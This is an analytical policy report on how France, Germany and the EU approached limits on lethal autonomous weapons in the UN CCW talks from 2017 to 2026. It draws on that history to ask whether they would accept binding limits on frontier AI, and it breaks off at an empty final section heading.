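# French and European diplomacy on autonomous weapons as evidence about binding limits on frontier AI

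## What is an autonomous weapon, and what makes a commitment binding?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a public commitment that is not legally binding, while other states wanted a treaty. Both countries have since moved towards negotiating an instrument, but whether it would be legally binding is undecided. European governments face a similar choice between binding limits and non-binding promises on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

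### Weapons that pick their own targets

Some autonomous weapons are decades old and fairly uncontroversial. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, tracks incoming missiles and fires on them faster than a sailor could approve each burst. The crew decides when to switch it on, and the system selects the targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system among weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person firing each shot. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising.

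A loitering munition, something between a drone and a missile, is a harder case. It circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. The Israeli-made Harpy homes in on radar emissions. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, and may not know at launch which one it will hit. ARI counts Harpy-class munitions among the systems with autonomous functions that states have fielded for decades. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes LAWS as "not yet in widespread development". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the term covers different systems in each.

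Diplomats have worked on that question for years and have only partly settled it. On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group on the subject adopted a characterization of LAWS by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyzes it phrase by phrase. The characterization covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without a human operator intervening. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair explains that the test is what the system is able to do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. By that test even Phalanx may qualify, since a gun that can destroy a missile can presumably also destroy a crewed aircraft.

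According to the chair, a weapon can also fall outside the characterization if the people planning an attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets and leave the system to determine which objects in that class to strike, the weapon remains within the characterization. A munition like the Harpy, which searches for any radar of a given type, would seem to fall within it.

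The paragraph is a "working characterization", in the chair's words, and not a legal definition. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and should not become a step towards a treaty. Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, suspects that the wording is broader than delegates intended. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Without that phrase, a sensor in a wider military network might count as part of a weapon merely because its data can feed into targeting.

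International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use, including autonomous ones. The dispute is about whether to add to that law. The most widely supported proposal is a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The version in the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* would ban unpredictable systems and systems that target people directly, and would limit the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. The expert group's draft has fewer restrictions. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but objected that it did not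 ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the United Nations' 1980 *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention itself restricts hardly anything. The rules are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states banned those weapons before anyone had used them.

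A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two of its protocols, and it can accept more later. In July 2023, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 126 states belonged to the convention, but 119 had accepted the protocol on fragments and only 97 had accepted the one on explosive remnants. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that consented to it, and it would take effect six months after twenty states had done so.

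Discussion of autonomous weapons began with informal meetings in 2014. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their 2016 review conference, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and it has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every party. It cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide what happens next at review conferences every five years and shorter meetings in between. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft the content without saying whether it would become a treaty or a declaration. Delegates call the chair's evolving draft, begun in 2024, the rolling text.

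One objecting state can block a decision in the CCW because the parties decide by consensus, a practice that is more habit than law. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief by Elvira Rosert of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, traces the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The rules of procedure specify no voting method and refer to Article 8 of the convention, under which states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the lack of a decision in 1980 set no rule for later votes and that the parties could choose another procedure. The parties kept to consensus anyway. UN records for the 2001 review conference include a prepared statement that they had proceeded by consensus and had taken no decisions by vote.

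Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia vetoed the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 review conference, and that the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition. What a European government proposed and supported is better evidence of its intentions than what the conference adopted, because a government that wanted a treaty and one that was relieved to see it fail ended up with the same document.

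States can start negotiations without the objectors' agreement. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the Secretary-General must promptly convene a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from a campaign for a treaty, puts the present threshold at 65 parties and counts 66 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. However, a statement of readiness in a meeting is not a written answer to a formal proposal, and some governments that favour negotiations may be reluctant to force them on the United States and Russia.

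The Article 8 route would also restart the argument over consensus once a text was finished. A majority can convene the conference, but the states that attend must still adopt any protocol "in the same manner" as the convention.

States can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did so in the Ottawa process of 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so in the Oslo process of 2007 and 2008, in both cases because opponents had made agreement in the CCW impossible. One drawback is that the opponents stay outside the new treaty and are not bound by it. Rosert's brief adds that governments hostile to a rule no longer have to hear the arguments for it, when repeated exposure to those arguments tends to shift their positions over time.

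### From principles to law

Governments that say they favour "rules" for a technology may mean different things. The table sets out the main forms of commitment, from loosest to firmest.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Nobody in law; states have only agreed to the wording | Criticism at the next meeting | It stops citing them |
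| Political declaration | Governments that endorse it, politically | Embarrassment and diplomatic pressure | It withdraws its endorsement, or quietly ignores the text |
| Code of conduct | Governments that subscribe, politically, to more detailed practices | Questions from other subscribers, sometimes with regular reports to go on | It announces that it no longer subscribes |
| Protocol or treaty | States that formally consent | A violation of international law, for which other parties can demand redress | Formal notice, with a waiting period of a year in the CCW |
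| Domestic or EU law | Companies, people and public bodies under its jurisdiction; EU law also binds member states | Fines and court orders; for a member state, a case before the EU's Court of Justice | It repeals its own law; EU law needs a new EU vote or an exit from the Union |

In 2018 and 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, which UNODA describes as reaffirming the relevance of IHL to the new technologies. These are the loosest kind of commitment, because a government could accept them without changing any weapons programme. A political declaration is somewhat more demanding, because a head of government or minister endorses it by name, and parliaments and journalists can later quote it to them. It also needs no ratification, so it can be ready in months.

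Voluntary codes of conduct sometimes become legally binding. In 1998 EU governments adopted a code on arms exports, with criteria for refusing licences and a duty to tell one another about refusals, but it had no legal force. Ten years later they turned it into a Common Position, which binds member states in law. A government that chooses a non-binding declaration may therefore oppose binding rules altogether or may only want them later, and a single such choice doesn't show which.

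Treaties differ from all of these mainly in how hard they are to leave. Under Article 9 of the United Nations convention, a state that wants to quit a protocol must give a year's notice. If it is fighting a war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the war ends, so a government cannot drop the rule when it would most like to. The convention is much weaker on enforcement. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and a party that suspects another of cheating can do little except protest. Domestic and EU law are easier to enforce, because a regulator can quickly fine a company, but they are also easier to undo, because a national parliament can quickly repeal its own statute.

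How binding a text is and how much it demands are separate questions. A declaration may promise a great deal without obliging anyone to deliver it, and a treaty may only restate duties that states already have. Turkey read the 2026 GGE text as this kind of restatement, telling the meeting that it took "must" to reflect existing obligations wherever the word appeared.

### What a binding limit on frontier AI would be

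A CCW protocol restricts what armed forces may do with a weapon. A binding limit on frontier AI would be a legal duty that restricts how models are developed or released, and it would fall first on companies. The object is also harder to pin down than a blinding laser. One model can write software, summarise case law and help plan a military operation, and the model at the frontier this year will be an ordinary one before long. Four kinds of limit come up in the debate:

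- Compulsory testing and reporting. Developers must check a model for dangerous abilities and tell a regulator about the results and about serious incidents. They may still train what they like.
- Conditions on release. A developer may not offer a model, or may not offer it in some forms, until it meets a set standard or an authority approves.
- A cap on training. The law sets a ceiling, most simply on the amount of computation that goes into training one model, and nobody may exceed it without permission.
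- A temporary halt. Developers stop training models beyond some level for a fixed period, or until they meet a stated safety condition.

These four limits place very different demands on governments. Testing requires a developer to spend some money and give up some secrecy, while a halt could make a country lose its place in the industry. The EU's AI Act already imposes testing and reporting duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models, so Europeans have accepted at least one kind of binding limit. It is less clear whether they would accept a cap or a halt, or whether they would accept any of the four as a treaty obligation and not only as a law they can amend among themselves.

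"Europe" here means France, Germany, and the EU with its other members. France and Germany are parties to the CCW, but the EU cannot join because the convention is open only to states. EU foreign policy generally needs unanimity, so France and Germany can each veto it. EU market law, including the AI Act, needs only a qualified majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, so either country can be outvoted and still be bound by the result.

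This report tests whether a state that preferred non-binding commitments in the autonomous weapons talks will also prefer them for frontier AI.

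## What did France and Germany propose in 2017?

France and Germany submitted a joint working paper, *For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts*, to the GGE's first session, held from 13 to 17 November 2017. They recommended a political declaration, suggested a code of conduct and a body of technical experts, and thought it too early for a ban. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists ten papers for that session in its archive, *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, including two from the United States and one each from Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement.

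### A declaration, a code and a committee

The declaration was the main proposal. Kayser and Beck (2018), in *Crunch Time*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quote the two governments' own list of what its signatories would commit themselves to:

- International law applies in full.
- People are accountable for the use of lethal weapon systems and responsible for their design and employment.
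- People take the ultimate decision to use lethal force.
- People keep "sufficient human control", which means having enough information about the weapon and its surroundings and understanding how the two interact.
- Each state develops practical national measures to carry out these commitments.

Much of this restates existing law. The item on human control goes furthest, but as worded it mostly requires knowledge. A commander who understood a weapon and the area it was flying over could arguably comply without being able to recall the weapon. The item on the ultimate decision similarly leaves open whether launching a munition that later picks its own target counts as taking that decision.

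The code of conduct would have been more detailed. As Kayser and Beck record, Germany told the GGE in 2018 that the code would commit governments politically to rules on how they develop and use LAWS. Germany also suggested that states share information about new weapons, perhaps even open certain facilities to one another, and develop best practices for export controls, especially on software. Voluntary visits would have let governments check on one another in a way the CCW itself doesn't offer.

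Ray Acheson, who reported on the November 2017 session for Reaching Critical Will, describes the committee as a body of technical experts within the CCW. Cuba objected that its membership would be limited, and Brazil shared the concern, according to Acheson's *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017). Every party can attend the GGE, whereas a small committee would presumably have drawn on the few countries with strong AI industries. France and Germany proposed the committee again in their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) and credited the idea to their 2017 paper.

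The two governments relied on national weapons reviews for legal checks. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. France and Germany wanted these reviews to be rigorous and more transparent. But each state reviews its own weapons, and Austria complained in 2018 that Article 36 "does not really create a common clear standard".

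Statements from the time differ on whether France and Germany had ruled out a treaty or only postponed it. In November 2017, by Acheson's account, they jointly called a prohibition premature. Belgium, which backed their paper, said the following year that its options did not "exclude the adoption of other political or legal options" once the debate had matured. France, speaking for itself in 2018, went further. Kayser and Beck summarise its position as being that negotiations would be premature and that a binding instrument was neither realistic nor desirable, given how hard it was to agree on what LAWS were. Its objection was therefore not only about timing. France also wanted to wait before adopting the declaration, which it thought the parties could do when their discussions were more mature.

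France and Germany argued that states did not necessarily need an exact definition of autonomous weapons to identify the principles that mattered, so a declaration could do without one. But France treated the lack of an agreed characterization as an obstacle to a treaty. Egypt disagreed, pointing out that states had begun work on banning blinding lasers without first defining them.

### A definition that covered no existing weapon

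France defined lethal autonomous weapons systems very narrowly. They had to have "total autonomy, without any form of human supervision from the moment of activation", and operate outside any chain of command. They also had to be able to act in a complex environment, override the rules people had given them and set new ones without anyone's approval. Germany went further in one respect, describing the ability to learn and "develop self-awareness" as indispensable to autonomy. In their joint statements, the two governments limited the discussion to "fully autonomous weapons, which do not exist to date".

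Almost no weapon an army might buy would meet all of these conditions. Phalanx does not, because a crew watches it and can switch it off. A Harpy may well fly unsupervised after launch, but it looks for the kinds of radar that people have specified and cannot give itself new rules. Even a drone that used image recognition to find and kill people inside a marked-out area would fall outside the definition if its commander could still reach it by radio. France held that communication links could provide sufficient control even if they were interrupted. The characterization that the GGE adopted in September 2026 is much broader.

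France also told the GGE that weapons beyond human supervision had no military use. A ban on LAWS, as France defined them, would therefore not have denied its armed forces anything they said they wanted. France still opposed a ban, perhaps partly because other states would have tried to widen the definition once negotiations began.

The French defence ministry's Defence Ethics Committee later named the excluded weapons "partially autonomous lethal weapon systems". Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* distinguished them from LAWS and said they may automate high-level functions and even some decisions if human command is maintained. The committee advised that France's refusal of LAWS should not extend to them. In *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), France likewise asked the GGE to leave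 out automated systems and any system with autonomy only in "low-level" functions.

Other governments defined autonomous weapons differently. Norway described them as weapons that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force without human intervention, and Estonia used a similar formula. Egypt and Brazil wanted the definition to include existing technology. Even in Germany, specialists close to government did not share the official view. A working paper from the Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2018), the federal academy for security policy, considered the steps of an attack, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, and concluded that some weapons already in service could complete them alone. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Berlin research institute SWP, also defined LAWS by what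 they can do without a person and noted that the principle was already in use.

The German Bundestag's technology assessment *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) helps to explain the disagreement. It agrees that autonomous weapons in the strict sense, able to fight in a complex and changing environment without any human control, did not yet exist. France was right about that. But the assessment also notes that governments' definitions regularly reflect their interests and negotiating positions, because everyone assumes that a treaty would restrict whatever the definition covers.

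### The rival proposals of 2018

By August 2018 the GGE had two concrete proposals before it. One was the Franco-German declaration. Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted the other, which UNODA records as a *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument*. They wanted the CCW's annual meeting that November to set up an open-ended expert group to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Their text was only a mandate, so it left the rules to the negotiators.

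Unlike the French approach, a rule about critical functions applies to any weapon that performs them, including one already in service, whether or not it can learn or disobey. Austria argued that such a rule would also be flexible enough to cover later technology, and wanted it in place before the weapons reached the battlefield.

Human Rights Watch (2018) backed the mandate and called for negotiations to begin in 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups now called Stop Killer Robots, thought states could finish a new CCW protocol by the end of that year. This was far too optimistic, since the parties still could not agree on the word "negotiate" in November 2026.

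In April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 26 governments that wanted an outright ban, up from 22, after Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the list. Austria was the only EU member on it. China, though counted, wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would have left it free to develop and build them. More states supported a treaty of some kind than a ban. Acheson found that a majority of the states taking part in November 2017 preferred a binding instrument, and the following April a group of African states asked for one "at the earliest", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018).

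At the other end, Kayser and Beck name Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as governments that considered any concrete measure premature. Britain's position was close to theirs. UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, reported from the August session that the British delegation backed the existing mandate and was not prepared to move to a negotiating one.

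France called its proposal a middle-ground solution, and the declaration did offer less than most participants wanted and more than the United States or Russia would accept. Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg supported it in April 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, while Italy and Spain showed interest without committing themselves. Finland came out in favour later that year. Estonia was not convinced that a new treaty was needed, and Greece thought existing law already provided the necessary framework. The European Parliament's position was much closer to Austria's. In September 2018 it voted by 82% for a resolution urging EU governments to work towards negotiations on a binding prohibition.

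Many delegations had asked for a treaty or a declaration. According to the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2018), the GGE rejected both at its August session, which ran eight hours over, and kept its existing mandate.

### A first step or the last one

Supporters expected the declaration to lead to further measures. Switzerland considered it a pragmatic and achievable next step that could build momentum, describe the weapons at issue and commit states to some level of human control. Bulgaria called it "an important interim step towards more tangible outcomes". The declaration was attractive because governments unwilling to discuss a treaty might still sign it, and by signing they would accept human control as a standard that others could hold them to.

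The most important military powers did not want to sign a declaration. The United States told the November 2017 session that it did not support developing one at that time, and Russia said that it wanted only "little steps". If France and Germany chose a declaration over a treaty to bring in the major military powers, they had not succeeded by the end of 2018. But the treaty proposal had done no better with those powers, and China warned that any treaty made outside the CCW without the "major players" would be meaningless.

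Opponents worried about what would happen if the declaration succeeded. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist who attended the talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called it "in fact a good first step", but he feared that some countries would join in order to make it the last one, leaving a declaration in place of a possible ban. He said this in *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. France and Germany could not have resolved his concern by improving the draft, because it was about how countries would use the declaration.

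Algeria could not envisage voluntary measures without a binding instrument, but thought they might follow a protocol banning the weapons. China asked for "fundamental solutions" and not "interim placebos". The Nobel Women's Initiative, an advocacy group, objected that a code of conduct might legitimise research towards fully autonomous weapons. Brazil wanted a treaty but did not entirely reject a declaration if it could help to produce a definition and a commitment to apply international humanitarian law.

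Much of this disagreement is about what follows a non-binding text. Such a text can lead to law, as the EU's 1998 code on arms exports did, or it can give governments something to point to when campaigners ask why there is no law. The outcome depends on whether the main sponsors keep pushing after the declaration is signed, so France and Germany's intentions for the next step matter.

Germany's governing parties went further in their coalition agreement of early 2018, a few months after the joint paper. They wrote that they "reject autonomous weapon systems devoid of human control" and called for such weapons to be "proscribed around the world". In Geneva, however, Germany continued to support the declaration. ECFR describes this as an attempt to please everyone, and reports that in March 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised Germany for going along with France's reluctance to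 accept binding rules. The German monthly Blätter complained that Germany and France were not working for a ban, or even for talks about one.

The pledge and the proposal are not strictly contradictory. Germany could say that a declaration was the first stage of a worldwide proscription, since the coalition agreement set no deadline and did not require a treaty. The agreement also left "human control" undefined, and Dahlmann and Dickow argued that Germany had to define the term before it could keep its promise. If Germany applied the definition it was using in Geneva, it would be promising to outlaw self-aware machines, which no one had. Still, a government that took worldwide proscription seriously would probably have supported the Austrian mandate alongside its own declaration, and Germany did not.

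### Eleven principles

The GGE did agree on a list of principles. In 2018 it drew up ten "possible" ones, and in 2019 it added one on the interaction between people and machines. Article 36 (2019), a British disarmament group, notes that this was the only new paragraph in the version the CCW's parties adopted that November.

Several of the principles restate the law. IHL applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Commanders must operate them within a responsible chain of command, and states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Other principles are closer to advice. States that develop or buy such systems should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and theft by terrorists, and should assess and reduce risks during design and testing. A few concern how states regulate the weapons: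 policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, diplomats should not describe the machines as if they were human, and the CCW is an appropriate place for the work.

The principles do not define LAWS or prohibit any weapon, and they do not require states to report on their actions. They are also weaker than the 2017 proposal on its central point. France and Germany wanted signatories to commit to "sufficient human control" and to humans making the ultimate decision to use lethal force. Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law, and its quality and extent may vary with the circumstances and the weapon. Being responsible for a decision is also different from making it, since a commander can be responsible for an attack whose target a machine selected.

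In return for the weaker wording, France and Germany won over the United States, Russia and Israel, which had refused a declaration or a treaty but joined the consensus on the principles. This is some evidence that a soft text can bring in reluctant powers, although it also shows how much content those countries were able to remove before they joined.

The two governments then turned the principles into the declaration they had failed to get in Geneva. On 26 September 2019, at the United Nations in New York, their foreign ministers, Heiko Maas and Jean-Yves Le Drian, invited colleagues to endorse the list as part of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German diplomatic initiative. Human Rights Watch (2019) wrote of ministers from "dozens of other countries", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted at least 16 who co-signed. Article 36 called this a "reframing", since the ministers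 were presenting the GGE's existing principles as a political declaration. But they also encouraged states to apply the principles worldwide and to work on "their further elaboration and expansion", and called on them to help the GGE develop "an effective and comprehensive normative and operational framework".

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and directed arms advocacy at Human Rights Watch, read the declaration as a step towards an "inevitable treaty". Her organisation urged France and Germany to start negotiating one. Sauer had feared that a soft text would end the talks, but in November 2019 the CCW's parties decided to continue them and gave the GGE a slightly stronger task. PAX (2019) reported that a few months earlier the word "development" was in brackets in the draft mandate because delegations had not accepted it. The final mandate kept the word,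 so the GGE could now work on developing parts of a "normative and operational framework" as well as clarifying them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked whether a framework meant more informal guidelines or a new treaty. The ministers who had endorsed the phrase in September had not specified which.

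## How had their position changed by the end of 2026?

By the end of 2026 France and Germany had accepted that states should prohibit some autonomous weapons, regulate the others and negotiate an instrument to do so. In 2017 they had called a prohibition premature. It is much less clear whether they wanted the new instrument to be legally binding, because reports conflict about what they asked for at the November 2026 review conference.

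### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The ministers who called for a "normative and operational framework" in 2019 had not specified what it would contain. France and Germany proposed its contents in their 2021 outline, which divided weapons with autonomous functions into two groups. States would renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate the rest so that people kept enough control to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). In July 2022 the two governments repeated this two-tier approach in a working paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The seven governments also treated any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL as already unlawful.

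Suppose an army releases armed drones over a city to kill enemy fighters. Their software classifies people as fighters from camera images and adjusts its criteria as it goes, so the commander cannot predict whom the drones will attack. They also accept no further orders, so the commander cannot call them off before their batteries run out. The two-tier approach would prohibit these drones because they operate outside the chain of command and nobody could make sure that they spared civilians.

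The Harpy, the munition that hunts for radar emissions, would fall under regulation. It attacks one type of target, and the people launching it decide where it flies. Under limits like those the ICRC proposes, they might have to confine it to an area with no civilian radars, restrict how long it can circle, and know enough about its sensors to foresee what it will strike. If an airport radar were nearby, they would need to choose a smaller area or a different weapon.

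Governments can support the two-tier approach and still disagree about which weapons to ban. For example, a drone might use image recognition to kill people inside a marked-out area while its commander stays in radio contact. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people directly. France and Germany would probably allow it, subject to regulation, because it is still under a human chain of command.

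The Franco-German prohibition may add little to existing commitments, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks and France had already said it had no use for weapons beyond human supervision. But if agreed, it would give national weapons reviews the common standard that Austria said was missing. The promise to regulate the remaining weapons was the bigger concession, because the regulations would apply to some that armies already own.

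The French and German governments made the same distinction at home. In their coalition agreement of late 2021, Germany's new governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. In 2024 France still distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which it renounced, from partially autonomous ones, which it wanted to keep and regulate.

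Meanwhile, both governments continued to support non-binding texts. In 2023 they endorsed a US-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which covers far more than LAWS and creates no legal obligations. The United States had refused to support a Franco-German declaration in 2017.

### Ready to negotiate

From 2024 the GGE debated a rolling text, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew up from states' proposals and revised over two and a half years. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he later told a preparatory meeting that the text had helped delegations move from political positioning to legal, military and technological questions. The group met formally for 30 days over three years.

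The draft's central requirement, ThePrint reported in March 2026, was "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The word "context" leaves the commander a good deal of discretion. A gun defending a warship needs less supervision on the open sea than near a busy port, for example. The requirement is close to the "sufficient human control" that France and Germany had proposed in 2017, so they could support the draft without giving up their earlier idea of control.

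In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 42 countries. They called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were therefore "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). France, Germany and twelve other NATO members were among the 42, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain was not, although it had often said it preferred the CCW as a forum.

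This statement is the firmest evidence that the two governments had changed their minds. France had once treated the lack of an agreed characterization as an obstacle. It now said it was ready to negotiate, a year before the GGE agreed on one. But an "instrument" can be a treaty or a declaration, and because the negotiations would take place "within the CCW", any party, including Russia, could still block the result.

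More governments took the same position over the following year. Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 by the end of 2025 and 76 by September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. The organisation also counted 130 states that supported a legally binding instrument in general, but notes that some of the 76 had not explicitly done so. A French or German signature on the 2025 statement is therefore good evidence that the government was willing to negotiate, but fairly weak evidence that it was willing to be bound.

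The rolling text had also become less demanding by the time the GGE adopted it on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

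Some of these deletions could matter a lot. Engineers determine much of an autonomous weapon's behavior when they choose its sensors and train its software, long before a commander switches it on. Rules that apply only to a weapon's use would affect those decisions indirectly, if at all. Traceability means being able to reconstruct why a system struck a particular target. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a civilian died because of a faulty sensor, a bad order or a lawful attack that went wrong.

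European governments reacted differently to the weaker text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute, but called it a solid basis for a protocol. Its delegate added that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Britain warmly welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", without mentioning a protocol. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to keep weapons under human control.

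### The split inside the EU

The EU's members disagreed about what kind of rules they wanted. Three of them, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, formally proposed a new protocol in October 2026 with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in three sessions during 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting later that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The proposal named no particular prohibitions, and negotiators would have started from the elements that the GGE had just agreed.

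Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had taken another side, co-sponsoring draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2025 that the United States supported. These articles also contained prohibitions and regulatory measures, but based them on existing international humanitarian law. A government could therefore accept them and still hold, roughly as the United States did, that the law needed to be clarified rather than extended.

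Votes in the UN General Assembly show a similar division. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. France and Germany voted for both. Poland and the three Baltic states abstained on the 2024 resolution, which set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a more direct resolution urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, so no EU member voted against negotiations. The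 resolution did not call for the instrument to be binding, which presumably made it easier for hesitant governments to support.

The EU could not simply adopt the majority view among its members, because its statements in Geneva need unanimous agreement, as its foreign policy decisions do. A member that dislikes a formal decision can abstain and let it pass without having to apply it. Still, France, Germany, Poland and the Baltic states would all have to at least tolerate a common call for a protocol. If the governments cannot agree, the EU leaves the subject out and each member speaks for itself.

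EU statements have therefore concentrated on points that all members accept: international law applies, and people must make decisions about lethal force, keep control of the weapons they use and remain accountable. The statements do not demand a treaty, as one would expect when countries that disagree about one, such as Ireland and Poland, have to approve the same text. The omission does not imply that the EU opposes a treaty.

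The EU can be blunt on subjects where its members agree. It has taken part in CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia accused it of abusing its observer status and wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". In the week before the review conference, two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting an agenda because of this dispute, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, objected that Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other members argued that the conditions would also undermine the conference president's powers.

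The European Parliament does not need unanimity and has taken a more ambitious position. It supported a ban on so-called killer robots in a 2018 resolution and again in January 2021. Its resolutions do not bind the Council or national governments, and its members will not have to implement a treaty or explain it to the military. Its votes are therefore better evidence of European political opinion than of what governments will sign.

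The Parliament does have power over the EU budget and many EU laws, though, and one of those laws limits autonomous weapons. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against people, with an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. This restricts only EU funding, so France or Germany could still pay for such a weapon from its own budget. But the regulation is legally binding, and EU governments accepted it when they could not jointly demand a treaty in Geneva. It needed only a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's consent.

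### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

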